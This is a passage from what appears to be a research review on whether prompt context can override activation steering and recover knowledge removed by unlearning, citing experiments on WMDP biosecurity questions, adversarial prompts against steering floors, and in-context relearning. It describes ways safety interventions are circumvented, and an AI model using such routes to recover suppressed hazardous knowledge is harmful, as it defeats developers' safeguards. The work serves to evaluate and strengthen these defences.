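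The 3.8% comes from favourable conditions. McKenzie and colleagues steered at layer 33 partly because corrections were easier to see there, and when they used one strength for all features, the recovery rate peaked at 1.0%. But their count excludes answers in which the model returned to the topic without saying so. They tried a second scoring method that included these silent recoveries, but dropped it because it rated gradual changes far higher than a human did. They also can't tell whether Llama-3.3-70B did better because of its size, design or training.

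### What the visible text contributes

The model might restart because it detects the added vector, or because it reads what it has written. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of trials, depending on the length of the opening. With steering on throughout, the rate for the same prompts was 2% to 3%. This is below 7.4% because the comparison needed long off-topic answers, which ruled out prompts where the model had corrected itself early. Without steering, about 95% of corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering.

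Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, but steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. The restarts complicate the belief account, in which examples of a behaviour make the model more likely to repeat it. A paragraph about body positions is an example of off-topic writing, but in an answer about probability it is also evidence of a mistake. Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B usually continued without restarting.

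A second control asked why the model stays on topic after a correction. For 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text, using a simpler relevance score:

| Steered text | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no text before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The inserted passage was as long as the model's corrected text. It raised the score by about 22 points, compared with 46 for the natural correction, so recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own wording may be more effective context than a generic passage, or that self-correction may activate other internal mechanisms.

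Selection could also explain some of the difference. The 447 cases were included because the correction had worked, whereas the continuations of inserted passages were new attempts that could fail. This selection alone would raise the third score, so the unexplained half is weak evidence for a special internal mechanism.

### Prompting for corrections and disabling features

McKenzie and colleagues then added an instruction telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of restarts improved the answer with or without the instruction, so recovery rose because the model restarted more often. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on written examples of self-correction produced the same pattern. Steering was still active in both cases, which may limit how good a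 corrected answer can be.

The instruction is the study's most direct evidence that a user's text can counter steering that is still being applied. It contained no worked examples, and neither did the system prompt that Panickssery and colleagues used against corrigibility steering.

McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in self-correction by comparing the model's activations on matching question-answer pairs with those on shuffled pairs, and found 26 candidates. Setting all 26 to zero during steered answers cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas zeroing random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%. The 26 features therefore seem to contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happened without them.

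The result is less certain on new prompts. On 20 prompts that were not used to find the features, disabling all 26 features reduced the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%. This is again a reduction of about a quarter, but with about 240 trials in each condition, it is a drop from 12 recoveries to 9. The paper's text gives a reduction of 30% to 45%, which matches its figures only for two subsets of the features. About half of the features were no more active on off-topic text than on on-topic text, so they don't work as a simple off-topic detector.

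Before a correction, these features were on average 4.4 times as active as in answers that needed no correction. Afterwards they were still 2.1 times as active. Together with the stray mention of Snell's law, this suggests that the steering still affects the model after it returns to the topic. The model partially undoes the steering, but only in the weakest sense, because the answer improves while the added vector stays in place. McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards irrelevant topics, so the rates could be quite different for steering that promotes honesty or suppresses harmful content.

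### Whether models detect steering

Some models can detect steering to a degree, though a model doesn't need to detect it to restart. The usual test comes from Lindsey (2025). As *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes it, the experimenter adds a concept's vector to the model's activations, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that Lindsey found Claude models could do this, but not reliably.

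A model that answers "yes" when asked whether it detects steering may not have detected it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that steering made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to report an injected thought, but also more likely to answer "yes" to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. This general shift toward "yes" explained the whole effect, though larger models may not have the same problem. *Latent Introspection* (2026) turns steering off before the model answers, so the vector can't directly affect the answer. Its experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, still found some detection.

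Models may also be noticing only that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B distinguished steered from unsteered trials better than chance. But when altered input text was a third possibility, models couldn't reliably tell it from altered activations. Detection rates also depend on which answers count. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tests two models with more than 200 billion parameters and excludes garbled and off-topic answers, which strong steering often produces.

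Training can make detection much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites Rivera and Africa (2026), who used light fine-tuning to reach up to 95.5% detection on concepts absent from the training data, with no false alarms. The fine-tuned models named the concept correctly 71.2% of the time. But a model could report an injected thought about cats and still keep writing about cats. To connect detection with recovery, an experiment would need to show that models recover more often in trials where they detect the steering.

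### Adding, removing and limiting

How much context can achieve also depends on the form of the steering. Context can offset an added vector, but not the removal of a direction. Two other methods change a concept's coordinate (how far an activation extends along the concept's direction) only when it passes a limit. For an experimenter who wants to suppress a concept, the four methods compare as follows:

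| Coordinate produced by the context | −1 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After adding −2 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| After removing the direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After removing positive values only | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After limiting it to at most +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the third method, removing a direction, as part of a technique for training steering directions. They report that when this technique was used to suppress a concept, the suppression withstood adversarial prompts that defeated a written instruction to avoid the concept. Some variants of the technique don't remove a direction, so this is only indirect evidence that removal resists context better than addition.

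*The Assistant Axis* (2026) comes closer to a test of context against a limit. It defines a direction that runs from other characters a model can play to its usual helpful assistant. Ordinary conversation moves the coordinate along this direction. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, it stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but fell when the user discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. The intervention sets a floor τ on the coordinate:

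h′ = h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the unit-length direction. If τ is 2, a coordinate of −1 rises to 2, while a coordinate of 3 stays the same.

Without the floor, a set of adversarial prompts drew harmful answers from three models in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases. The floor cut the rate by nearly 60% in the two models that received it, without lowering overall performance on four tests of general ability. The experimenters chose the best settings using the same adversarial prompts, so the reduction might be smaller on new ones.

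A 60% cut from rates in that range would still leave 26% to 35% of answers harmful. The floor guarantees a minimum coordinate at the layers where it applies, but not the behaviour. As with removal, the prompts could still work through other directions, or at layers without a floor.

### Steering that responds to the activation

Some newer methods calculate the strength of steering from the current activation, which already reflects the context. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, call their version CLAS. In simplified notation, the edit at each layer is:

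h′ = h + (c·h + k)d

The direction d is fixed and has length 1. Training sets the vector c and the constant k, using ten examples of the desired output for each task. If c is zero, CLAS is ordinary steering with strength k. If c equals −d and k is zero, it removes the direction d. Over 11 tasks, steered Llama-3.1-70B averaged 88.0% accuracy with CLAS, compared with 74.4% with a fixed strength. Across the four models tested, the gain was large for step-by-step mathematics and negligible for changing the sentiment of a text.

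CLAS changes the amount it adds in response to context, but the change doesn't necessarily counteract the context. Suppose CLAS has to suppress a concept, k is −2, and a context pushes the coordinate to +3. If c is −0.5d, CLAS adds −3.5, and the result is −0.5. If c is +0.5d, CLAS adds only −0.5, and the result is +2.5. Unless the training examples include contexts that oppose the steering, nothing ensures that c has the right sign.

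Feedback controllers aim for resistance more directly, by measuring how far the coordinate is from a target and correcting the error. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* does this only while building its steering vectors from training texts, and the vectors are then fixed, so a new context can't change them. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) applies feedback while the model runs, measuring the latest token's coordinate at each layer and adding a correction proportional to the error. If the target is 0 and the correction covers 80% of the error, a coordinate of +3 becomes +0.6 and one of +5 becomes +1. The context keeps a fifth of its influence, and a full correction would be the same as removing the direction.

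Skifstad and colleagues tested this on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from Llama-3-8B from 5.14% to 0.12%. On questions based on common misconceptions, it raised the share of true answers from Qwen-2.5-14B from 55% to 81%, but it lowered the model's score on the general test MMLU from 78.8% to 71.7%. Prompts that invite toxic text or false answers often counteract the steering, but the experiments don't vary how strongly they do so.

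A controller can also add up past errors and keep increasing the strength until none remains. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) analyses this for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens in parallel instead of writing them one at a time. Let p measure how far the model leans towards the desired answer, and suppose, with invented numbers, that each step changes it as follows:

new p = 0.5·(old p) + 0.1·m + d

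Here m is the steering strength and d is the pull of the particular example. With a constant strength, p settles at 0.2m + 2d. Reaching 0.8 takes a strength of 5 when d is −0.1, but 8 when d is −0.4. A controller that adds up errors finds the right strength without being given d. But if strengths above 6 make the text incoherent, the controller can't reach 0.8 with coherent text when d is −0.4 either, because that still takes a strength of 8.

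*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) keeps the steering strength constant and uses feedback to decide which tokens to steer. The method is more likely to steer a token when the current and recent activations fall short of a target. Steering about half of the tokens towards fear or sadness achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them. If the context strongly opposed the steering, the method could at most steer every token, which is ordinary fixed-strength steering.

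No one appears to have published a test of any of these adaptive methods against a growing number of opposing examples. Such a test would show whether the trade-off between shots and steering strength still holds when the method can adjust the strength. With the constants from the worked example of the belief account, keeping the log-odds at −4 would take m = −4 at 256 shots and m = −8 at 1,024. To counteract a long context, a controller might therefore have to steer so strongly that the model's answers become useless.

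## Whether related context brings unlearned knowledge back

Unlike steering, unlearning is finished before the model reads its prompt, so the right text might bring out any knowledge still in the weights. In-context relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge after the model reads related text that doesn't contain the answer. Text that contains the answer doesn't test this, because the model can repeat it. Some experiments have found in-context relearning. Others have looked for it and not found it, but those failures are harder to interpret than they seem.

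### Summaries of Harry Potter

An early test used a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, using text that replaced names and terms from the books with generic ones. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked how well this had worked with Eldan and Russinovich's own measure, Familiarity. The model continues a short passage, and GPT-4 grades the continuation from 0 to 3 by how clearly it reveals details of the books that weren't in the passage. Familiarity is the average score across continuations, where a grade of 3 counts as 1, a grade of 2 as 0.2, and lower grades as 0.

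The unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% below the original model, so the original must have scored about 0.39. A score of 0.09 over 100 continuations could come from nine unmistakable references to the books, or from five such references and twenty details typical of wizard stories in general.

Lynch and colleagues then placed general text about Harry Potter before each passage. They used either the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the series, in a one-paragraph and a three-paragraph version. Adding this text raised the unlearned model's score above 0.09 and narrowed its gap with the original model.

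The summaries were meant to leave out the answers, but they name Hogwarts, Voldemort and the main characters. GPT-4 had instructions to ignore references already in the prompt. If GPT-4 saw only the passage as the prompt, without the summary, it would have counted a name copied from the summary as recovered knowledge.

In another of their tests, the unlearned model answered trivia questions about the books with no added context. It did about as well as the original, and better on questions that called for a short written answer. Unlearning seems to have changed the words this model used when continuing a story much more than what it knew, which makes the recovery less surprising.

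### A second attempt at the same question

Newer work tests unlearning methods that also lower question-answering scores. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) applied GA, NPO and RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, with the biosecurity questions of WMDP as the target. It also tested versions of GA and NPO with an extra loss to protect general knowledge. After unlearning, the models scored between 25% and 32%, down from 67% for the original Llama and 63% for the original Zephyr.

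Pan and Wang then gave each model a second attempt under three conditions. In the first, they only asked it to reconsider. In the second, they told it when its answer was wrong. In the third, they also removed the wrong letter from the options it could choose.

Removing a letter changes what a guesser would score. A guesser gets 25% of four-option questions right at the first attempt. On the other 75% it now has three options left, so it gets a third of those right as well:

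25% + 75% × 1/3 = 50%

On the questions it first missed, its score is 33%.

Related context raised the accuracy of Llama with GA from 25.0% to 75.7%, and the model correctly answered 67.5% of the questions it had first missed. With NPO, it reached 70.2% overall and 60.3% on the questions it had first missed. With RMU, it reached 53.8% overall and 36.8% on the missed questions, and the latter is only a little better than guessing. The unedited Llama reached 83.1%, so GA had left most of the model's ability to answer these questions intact.

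Context may not be the cause of this, though. Suppose the correct answer is C, and a model's scores for the four letters are 5 for A, 1 for B, 4 for C and 1 for D. The model answers A. If the experimenter then removes A, it answers C, even without any feedback. To separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of removing an option, the experimenter would have to check which letter scored second in the first round.

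The other two conditions leave all four letters available, so any change must come from the text. When Pan and Wang told the GA model that its answers were wrong, it changed 58% of them and its accuracy rose to 59.2%. These figures imply that about 79% of its new answers were correct, compared with 33% for guessing. The RMU model changed only 18% of its wrong answers, and about 39% of the new ones were correct.

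The request to reconsider is the cleanest test of the three because it gives no information about the answer, so a model that was guessing would stay at 25%. On Llama, accuracy rose to 41.5% with GA and 47.8% with NPO, and one of the protected versions of NPO reached 52.8%. The effect was weaker on Zephyr, where NPO stayed at 25.1% and the best result was 36.6%. Accuracy with RMU didn't improve on either model.

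Text alone can bring back much of what GA and NPO suppress. But the only biology in that text was the question itself, so it is doubtful that the recovery depends on the context being related.

### Related and unrelated dialogue

Pan and Wang tested this directly by starting with a short dialogue. A simulated user asked five questions, confirmed correct answers and corrected wrong ones, and then asked the test question. The five questions were about either biosecurity or sociology, and were either multiple-choice or open. The scores on the biosecurity test, in percent, were:

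| Model | No dialogue | Biosecurity, multiple-choice | Biosecurity, open | Sociology, multiple-choice | Sociology, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unedited | 67.3 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama, GA | 25.1 | 25.5 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama, NPO | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 31.8 | 29.4 |
| Llama, RMU | 27.2 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| Zephyr, GA | 25.1 | 33.6 | 24.7 | 31.3 | 25.5 |
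| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 24.6 | 24.7 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.0 | 25.3 | 26.5 | 29.9 | 30.0 |

Where scores rose, the gains were much smaller than after a second attempt. Llama with NPO had lost 42 points and regained about six, whether the dialogue was about biosecurity or sociology. For Zephyr with GA, the format mattered far more than the topic. The largest gain was ten points, for Zephyr with a protected version of NPO after multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. That model gained only one point from sociology, so the topic helped in its case.

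The models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, partly explain this. GA had lowered Llama's MMLU score from 57.4% to 24.8%, and NPO had lowered it to 27.7%. These models had lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on almost every subject, which is a failure because unlearning is supposed to remove only the targeted knowledge. After the sociology dialogue, Llama with NPO rose to 35.8% on MMLU, so at least part of what returned was a general ability to answer such questions, and the biosecurity score rose with it. RMU was more selective and left Llama's MMLU score at 55.2%.

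### Worked examples that mostly fail

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) got a mostly negative result on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. They tested RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't compare the model being unlearned with the original model. OrthoGrad removes from each unlearning step the part that would interfere with material the model should keep.

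Diamant and colleagues placed worked examples before each biosecurity question. Some came from the hazardous test set itself. Others came from 100 safe, expert-level questions on neighbouring topics, which they had generated with GPT-5.2, or from the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU. Zephyr's scores on the biosecurity test, in percent, were:

| Method | No examples | Hazardous topic | Safe neighbouring topics | General biology |
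|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.9 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 28.6 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 26.7 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 28.8 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 39.7 | 47.1 | 55.8 |

For four of the five methods, examples left the score near 25% or lowered it towards 25%. The exception was ELM, where general biology examples restored about three quarters of the lost score, and the score mostly rose with the number of examples. On Llama, examples raised ELM's score much less, from 33.2% to 39.1% at best.

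For ELM on Zephyr, examples helped more the further they were from the hazardous topic. This is hard to explain if context acts like training, because examples from the forgotten topic expose the model's errors most directly and so should produce the most useful gradient. The order makes more sense if unlearning also weakens the evidence from hazardous examples, while general biology examples still indicate that the answers come from someone competent. This explanation is a guess based on one model. There were no worked examples from outside biology, so ELM might have recovered just as well after sociology questions.

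### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears when the examples have the same format. Pan and Wang also replaced the dialogue with five fixed, correctly answered examples. Multiple-choice examples on biosecurity raised Llama with NPO from 25.3% to 35.2%, but the same questions in open form left it at 25.8%. Diamant and colleagues' worked examples resemble the open form, since the sample they print gives the text of the answer and no options. Their Llama with NPO scored 24.7% after hazardous examples. Both experiments therefore found almost no recovery from open examples, and only Pan and Wang tried multiple-choice examples, which show the model how to pick a letter.

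This also limits what the recoveries mean. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning, accuracy returned to its original level when the experimenters scored the answer's letter, but not when they scored its text. The paper didn't test context in this comparison, but the same could easily happen with context.

Feedback that the model's first answer was wrong also ruled out one option, which the worked examples did not do.

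Pan and Wang strengthened unlearning by raising the learning rate for GA and NPO, which changes the weights more. Recovery shrank, both after a second attempt and after dialogue. But the models also changed their answers less often when told they were wrong, until they almost never did. Pan and Wang call this rigidity and doubt that it reflects deeper removal of knowledge.

Context did little to restore knowledge unlearned with RMU in any of the experiments. In *RA²* (2026), Zephyr with RMU scored 27.7% with an unrelated MMLU passage before the question and 27.3% without it. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) likewise found average gains near zero from in-context learning for five unlearning methods on three models, with Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare as the targets. Because no method showed a clear gain, it's hard to tell whether no context could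 recover the knowledge or the context used was too weak.

### No recovery is not the same as erasure

Knowledge may remain in a model even if no prompt brings it back. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts RMU and NPO as erasure because prompting does not recover what they remove, though it allows that fine-tuning might. Pan and Wang's second attempts contradict this classification for NPO, at least for the versions they trained. For RMU, we still have to ask what besides erasure could keep a score at 25%.

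A model with erased knowledge still uses the question to answer as well as it can without that knowledge, while an unresponsive model gives answers that hardly depend on the question. Both can score 25% on a four-option test, but they should behave differently elsewhere.

An erased model might score above the 25% expected by chance. *Position* points out that a model trained without the forget set may still answer some questions from what it learned elsewhere. A model that knew no biology could also do much better than chance by favouring long answers. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biosecurity questions.

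The safe neighbouring questions are a more direct check, because a model that had lost only hazardous knowledge should still answer them. The unedited models got 98% to 100% of them right. After unlearning, with no examples, scores ranged from 26% to 67%. When Diamant and colleagues placed worked examples before the questions, scores fell to 25% or 26% for every method except ELM. Zephyr with SimNPO dropped from 67% to 25%, even when the examples were themselves safe questions. The weights were the same in both tests, so the examples must have stopped the model from using knowledge it still had.

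By contrast, Zephyr unlearned with ELM scored 28% on the safe questions without examples, 77% after hazardous examples and 93% after safe ones. Its low score without examples was therefore mostly due to unresponsiveness, which the examples removed. Its recovery on the hazardous questions looks more like starting to answer again than relearning a topic, though it could not have reached 55.8% unless the hazardous knowledge was still there.

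RMU shows the same problem on an even wider range of questions. Llama with RMU scored 55.2% on MMLU with no dialogue, 60.9% after five multiple-choice questions on sociology, and 22.95% after five on biosecurity. A model scoring this low fails at law and history too, so its failure on biosecurity questions doesn't show whether it still has the knowledge.

The sociology dialogue is a better test of RMU. After it, the model answered general questions well but still scored only 28.6% on biosecurity. That is consistent with erasure, but a biosecurity question is itself the kind of text RMU trains the model to scramble, so the question could cause the failure regardless of what comes before it.

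### One letter for every question

Some of these scores are too regular to come from guessing. A model that always chooses the same letter scores exactly the share of questions for which that letter is correct, and it gets the same score in every condition where it keeps choosing that letter.

Across both models, Diamant and colleagues report 30 scores on WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions for unlearned models that read worked examples. Twelve of those scores are either 24.67% (314 correct answers) or 24.74% (315 correct answers). A model that guessed at random would get one of these two scores about one time in twenty. Pan and Wang, who used different unlearned models, also got 24.67% for Llama with RMU after both biosecurity dialogues and for several versions of Zephyr.

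The pattern is even clearer on the 100 safe questions. Excluding ELM, 14 of the 16 scores with examples in the context are exactly 25%. Random guessing would get exactly 25 questions right only about 9% of the time.

The 22.95% on MMLU is close to a score from work on an unrelated problem. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a model with heavily compressed weights that scored 22.97% on MMLU and answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions.

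The claim that these models had settled on one letter is an inference from the scores. Counting the letters each model chose would confirm or refute it. If the claim is true, it would also explain why Pan and Wang's RMU model changed so few answers when told they were wrong.

The scoring method helps hide such behaviour. Both experiments compare only the model's scores for A, B, C and D, so one letter always counts as the answer, even if the model would have written something else. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, an apology for not knowing the answer. An NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time and an RMU model 62.5%, compared with 12.4% for the original model. But choosing the apology doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, because unlearning may have taught it to prefer that option.

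### Answering more and knowing more

If models are free not to answer, one can separate responsiveness from knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reported accuracy over all questions and accuracy over only those that the model answered. Dividing the first by the second gives the share it answered. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with RMU and with LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent:

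| Method and test | Examples in the context | Answered | Correct when answered | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biosecurity | none | 36% | 29.6% | 10.8% |
| RMU, biosecurity | five on elementary mathematics | 70% | 30.4% | 21.3% |
| LLMU, general biology | none | 20% | 57.2% | 11.7% |
| LLMU, general biology | five on college chemistry | 62% | 64.3% | 39.6% |

With RMU, related context doubled the overall score, almost entirely because the model answered more questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered did not improve, so the higher score is little evidence of recovered knowledge. With LLMU, the model was right more than half the time when it answered, even without examples. It still had much of the knowledge but rarely used it until five chemistry questions were added to the prompt.

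RMU looked less thorough when Doshi and Stickland used it to remove general biology. Five examples on jurisprudence raised accuracy on answered questions from 34.2% to 42.4%. They chose the most effective of several contexts in each case, which probably exaggerates the gains a little. The questions a model answers may also be easier than the rest. Even so, reporting both numbers would have made several later results much easier to interpret.

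### Comparing with a model that never learned

None of these experiments included a model known to lack the knowledge. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) did, using small models taught the birthplaces of invented people. One model never learned 48 of the birthplaces. Others learned them all and then unlearned those 48 with their lower layers frozen. The frozen layers computed exactly what they had before unlearning, so they still encoded the facts.

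From their answers alone, Kaleem could not distinguish models that provably contained the facts from one that had never seen them. The statistic used to measure separation is 0.5 when two models are indistinguishable and 0 or 1 when they separate perfectly. It was between 0.51 and 0.58 for the models' answers, including answers to reworded questions.

The probability of the right answer was more revealing. A model that was never taught about a person should not rank that person's true birthplace below other cities. On Qwen3-0.6B, the never-taught model gave the true city an average log-probability of −11.4. After RMU the average was 8 lower, which makes the true city about 3,000 times less likely, and after NPO it was 23 to 46 lower. Some of the drop was general damage, because NPO also lowered the probabilities for people that no model had learned about, but the probabilities always fell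 further for the forgotten people.

Probes trained on the activations could read the forgotten birthplaces from the NPO and RMU models no better than from the never-taught model. Yet after fine-tuning on half of the forgotten people, both unlearned models did better on the other half than the never-taught model. So the facts were no longer readable in the simple form a probe detects, but something that made relearning easier remained. These models have fewer than 600 million parameters and learned the facts by fine-tuning, so knowledge from pretraining may behave differently.

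Kaleem didn't test whether context could bring the facts back, but the comparison with a never-taught model suggests how to do it. Suppose a fact has a log-probability of −19 after unlearning and −11 in a model that never learned it. A context that raises it from −19 to −12 has lifted the suppression, but the rise isn't evidence that the model still knows the fact. Only a log-probability higher than the never-taught model's with the same context would show that the fact had come back.

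## Whether using supplied information counts as undoing unlearning

Tests of in-context relearning keep the answer out of the prompt. In ordinary use, the prompt often contains the answer because a user pastes in a document or a search tool retrieves one. An unlearned model may then answer correctly because the prompt has reintroduced the information, without using anything that unlearning was supposed to remove. A correct answer alone therefore doesn't show that unlearning failed.

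### Rebuilding a tiger

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that no unlearning method can prevent reintroduction. In their example, a model builds its concepts of animals from six basic features:

- a cat has ears, eyes and a tail
- a tiger is a cat that is big and striped
- a zebra is big and striped, and gallops

Suppose a developer doesn't want the model to reason about tigers, and an unlearning method removes the concept "tiger" perfectly. The model keeps "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other animals. A user can then write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model would then make mistakes about zebras.

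A better unlearning method wouldn't help, because the best it could produce is a model that never learned about tigers, and the same description would work on that model too. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that unlearning alone can't regulate what a model does, and that developers would also have to filter its inputs and outputs for as long as it is in use. They expect filters to be imperfect as well, partly because the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

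Their paper contains no experiments, and part of its conclusion follows from its definitions. It defines knowledge as any information available to the model, including the text of the prompt. Unlearning changes only the weights, so it cannot remove knowledge supplied in the prompt. The claim that a model can make good use of a description of something it was never trained on does need evidence.

A chess experiment gives some evidence that the rest of a model's training can supply most of a missing skill. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a model on ordinary games but never trained it to predict the reply to a check. A player in check must deal with the threat to the king at once. The model gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. But in positions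 with several legal replies, the legal reply it ranked highest was the move played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance.

So the model had learned from the rest of the game which replies were good, and mostly lacked the rule that it had to reply. Marosi and Antal supplied that rule through further training rather than in a prompt, so their result supports only half of the tiger argument.

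### What a never-trained model would score

Reintroduction can undo unlearning in the weakest sense. To find out whether any old knowledge came back, one has to give the same text to a never-trained model like Kaleem's. With invented scores on four-option questions about tigers, the comparison might look like this:

| Model | Without the description | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on tigers | 40% | 80% |
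| Unlearned | 25% | 80% |

The description raised the unlearned model's score by 55 points and the never-trained model's by 40. The unlearned model started 15 points lower, perhaps because unlearning had made it unresponsive, and both models ended with the same score. The never-trained model had no knowledge to recover, so the unlearned model's larger gain isn't recovered knowledge.

If the unlearned model had reached 90%, it would have been using something the never-trained model lacked, most likely what it had once learned about tigers. If it had reached only 50%, unlearning would have damaged its ability to use the description.

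Even if the two models score equally, the unlearned model may retain some knowledge, because that knowledge could raise its score by ten points while damage to its reading ability lowers it by ten. Testing both models with a description of an animal that neither has encountered would measure the damage separately.

The description must also leave some questions unanswered, because otherwise both models may score 100%, and the comparison can't detect leftover knowledge. In a more sensitive test, researchers would tell both models only that a tiger is a big cat and then ask about its coat. If the unlearned model answered "striped" more often than the never-trained one, it must have kept some knowledge of tigers.

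This control is needed even when a model learns quickly. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training data, the first million tokens, about 1% of what a new model needed to learn the rule, moved a third of the chess model's probability away from moves that ignored the check. The partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an arbitrary rule as to learn the real one, though both rules were equally hard for a new model. A model can thus learn a real skill quickly because the skill fits with everything else the model has learned. An unlearned model that recovers after a few examples might be doing the same.

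Researchers seldom run the never-trained control, a model trained from scratch without the concept, because of its cost. Peleg and colleagues call it the ideal standard but prohibitively expensive, so they used questions about invented authors instead. All ten of their models scored 0% on these questions. This shows how models score on a subject they know nothing about, but not how well a model that had never read about Harry Potter would use a page about him.

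### Models trained without the topic

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) come closest to a full-scale control in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with or without text related to hazardous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, or 8% to 9% of all documents. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

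Without any added context, the models scored as follows:

| Test | Unfiltered | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| WMDP biosecurity, easily guessed questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biosecurity, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% |

In the version without options, the model reads only the question, and the experimenters check which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. The filtered model did no better than chance on this version, yet it got 40% of the ordinary multiple-choice questions right. The options alone reveal a lot about the correct answer, since three other models scored 50% to 55% when they saw the options without the question.

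Many of the unlearned models in earlier experiments scored only about 25% on the ordinary questions, worse than this filtered model. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the low scores are another sign that unlearning had made those earlier models unresponsive.

To test how well models use supplied information, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind the models, suggests in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that the small remaining gap may exist because the best performance combines stored knowledge with what the model reads.

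Most of the filtered models' improvement must have come from the abstracts they were given, since the models had little relevant knowledge to recover. If an unlearned model did equally well with the same abstracts, that would not be evidence that its old knowledge had returned. The small gap between filtered and unfiltered models also makes leftover knowledge hard to detect with this test.

O'Brien and colleagues released their models and suggest using them to study unlearning. Researchers could make the unfiltered model unlearn the topic and then compare it with the filtered one, preferably using passages that leave out part of the answer. Such passages would also test the tiger argument more fully, because the models would have to combine the text with what they learned in training.

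Filtered models could still use supplied information, but those that also had circuit breaking tended to get the biology questions wrong even when the abstract contained the answer. Circuit breaking, which resembles RMU, trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text end up at right angles to the original ones. However, when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with supplied text, none of the models they tested resisted.

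### When the model should use what it is given

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, treat the same inability as a fault. They focus on harmless but protected material, such as copyrighted book chapters or a user's own records. A company may have to remove such material from a model's weights, but a user who supplies it can still reasonably expect help.

The researchers trained Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B on questions and answers about invented authors, then made the models unlearn 5% of them. They asked each question about the unlearned material twice, once alone and once with the correct answer in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the responses right or wrong, and its marks matched a human's on 97.5% of 120 sampled responses.

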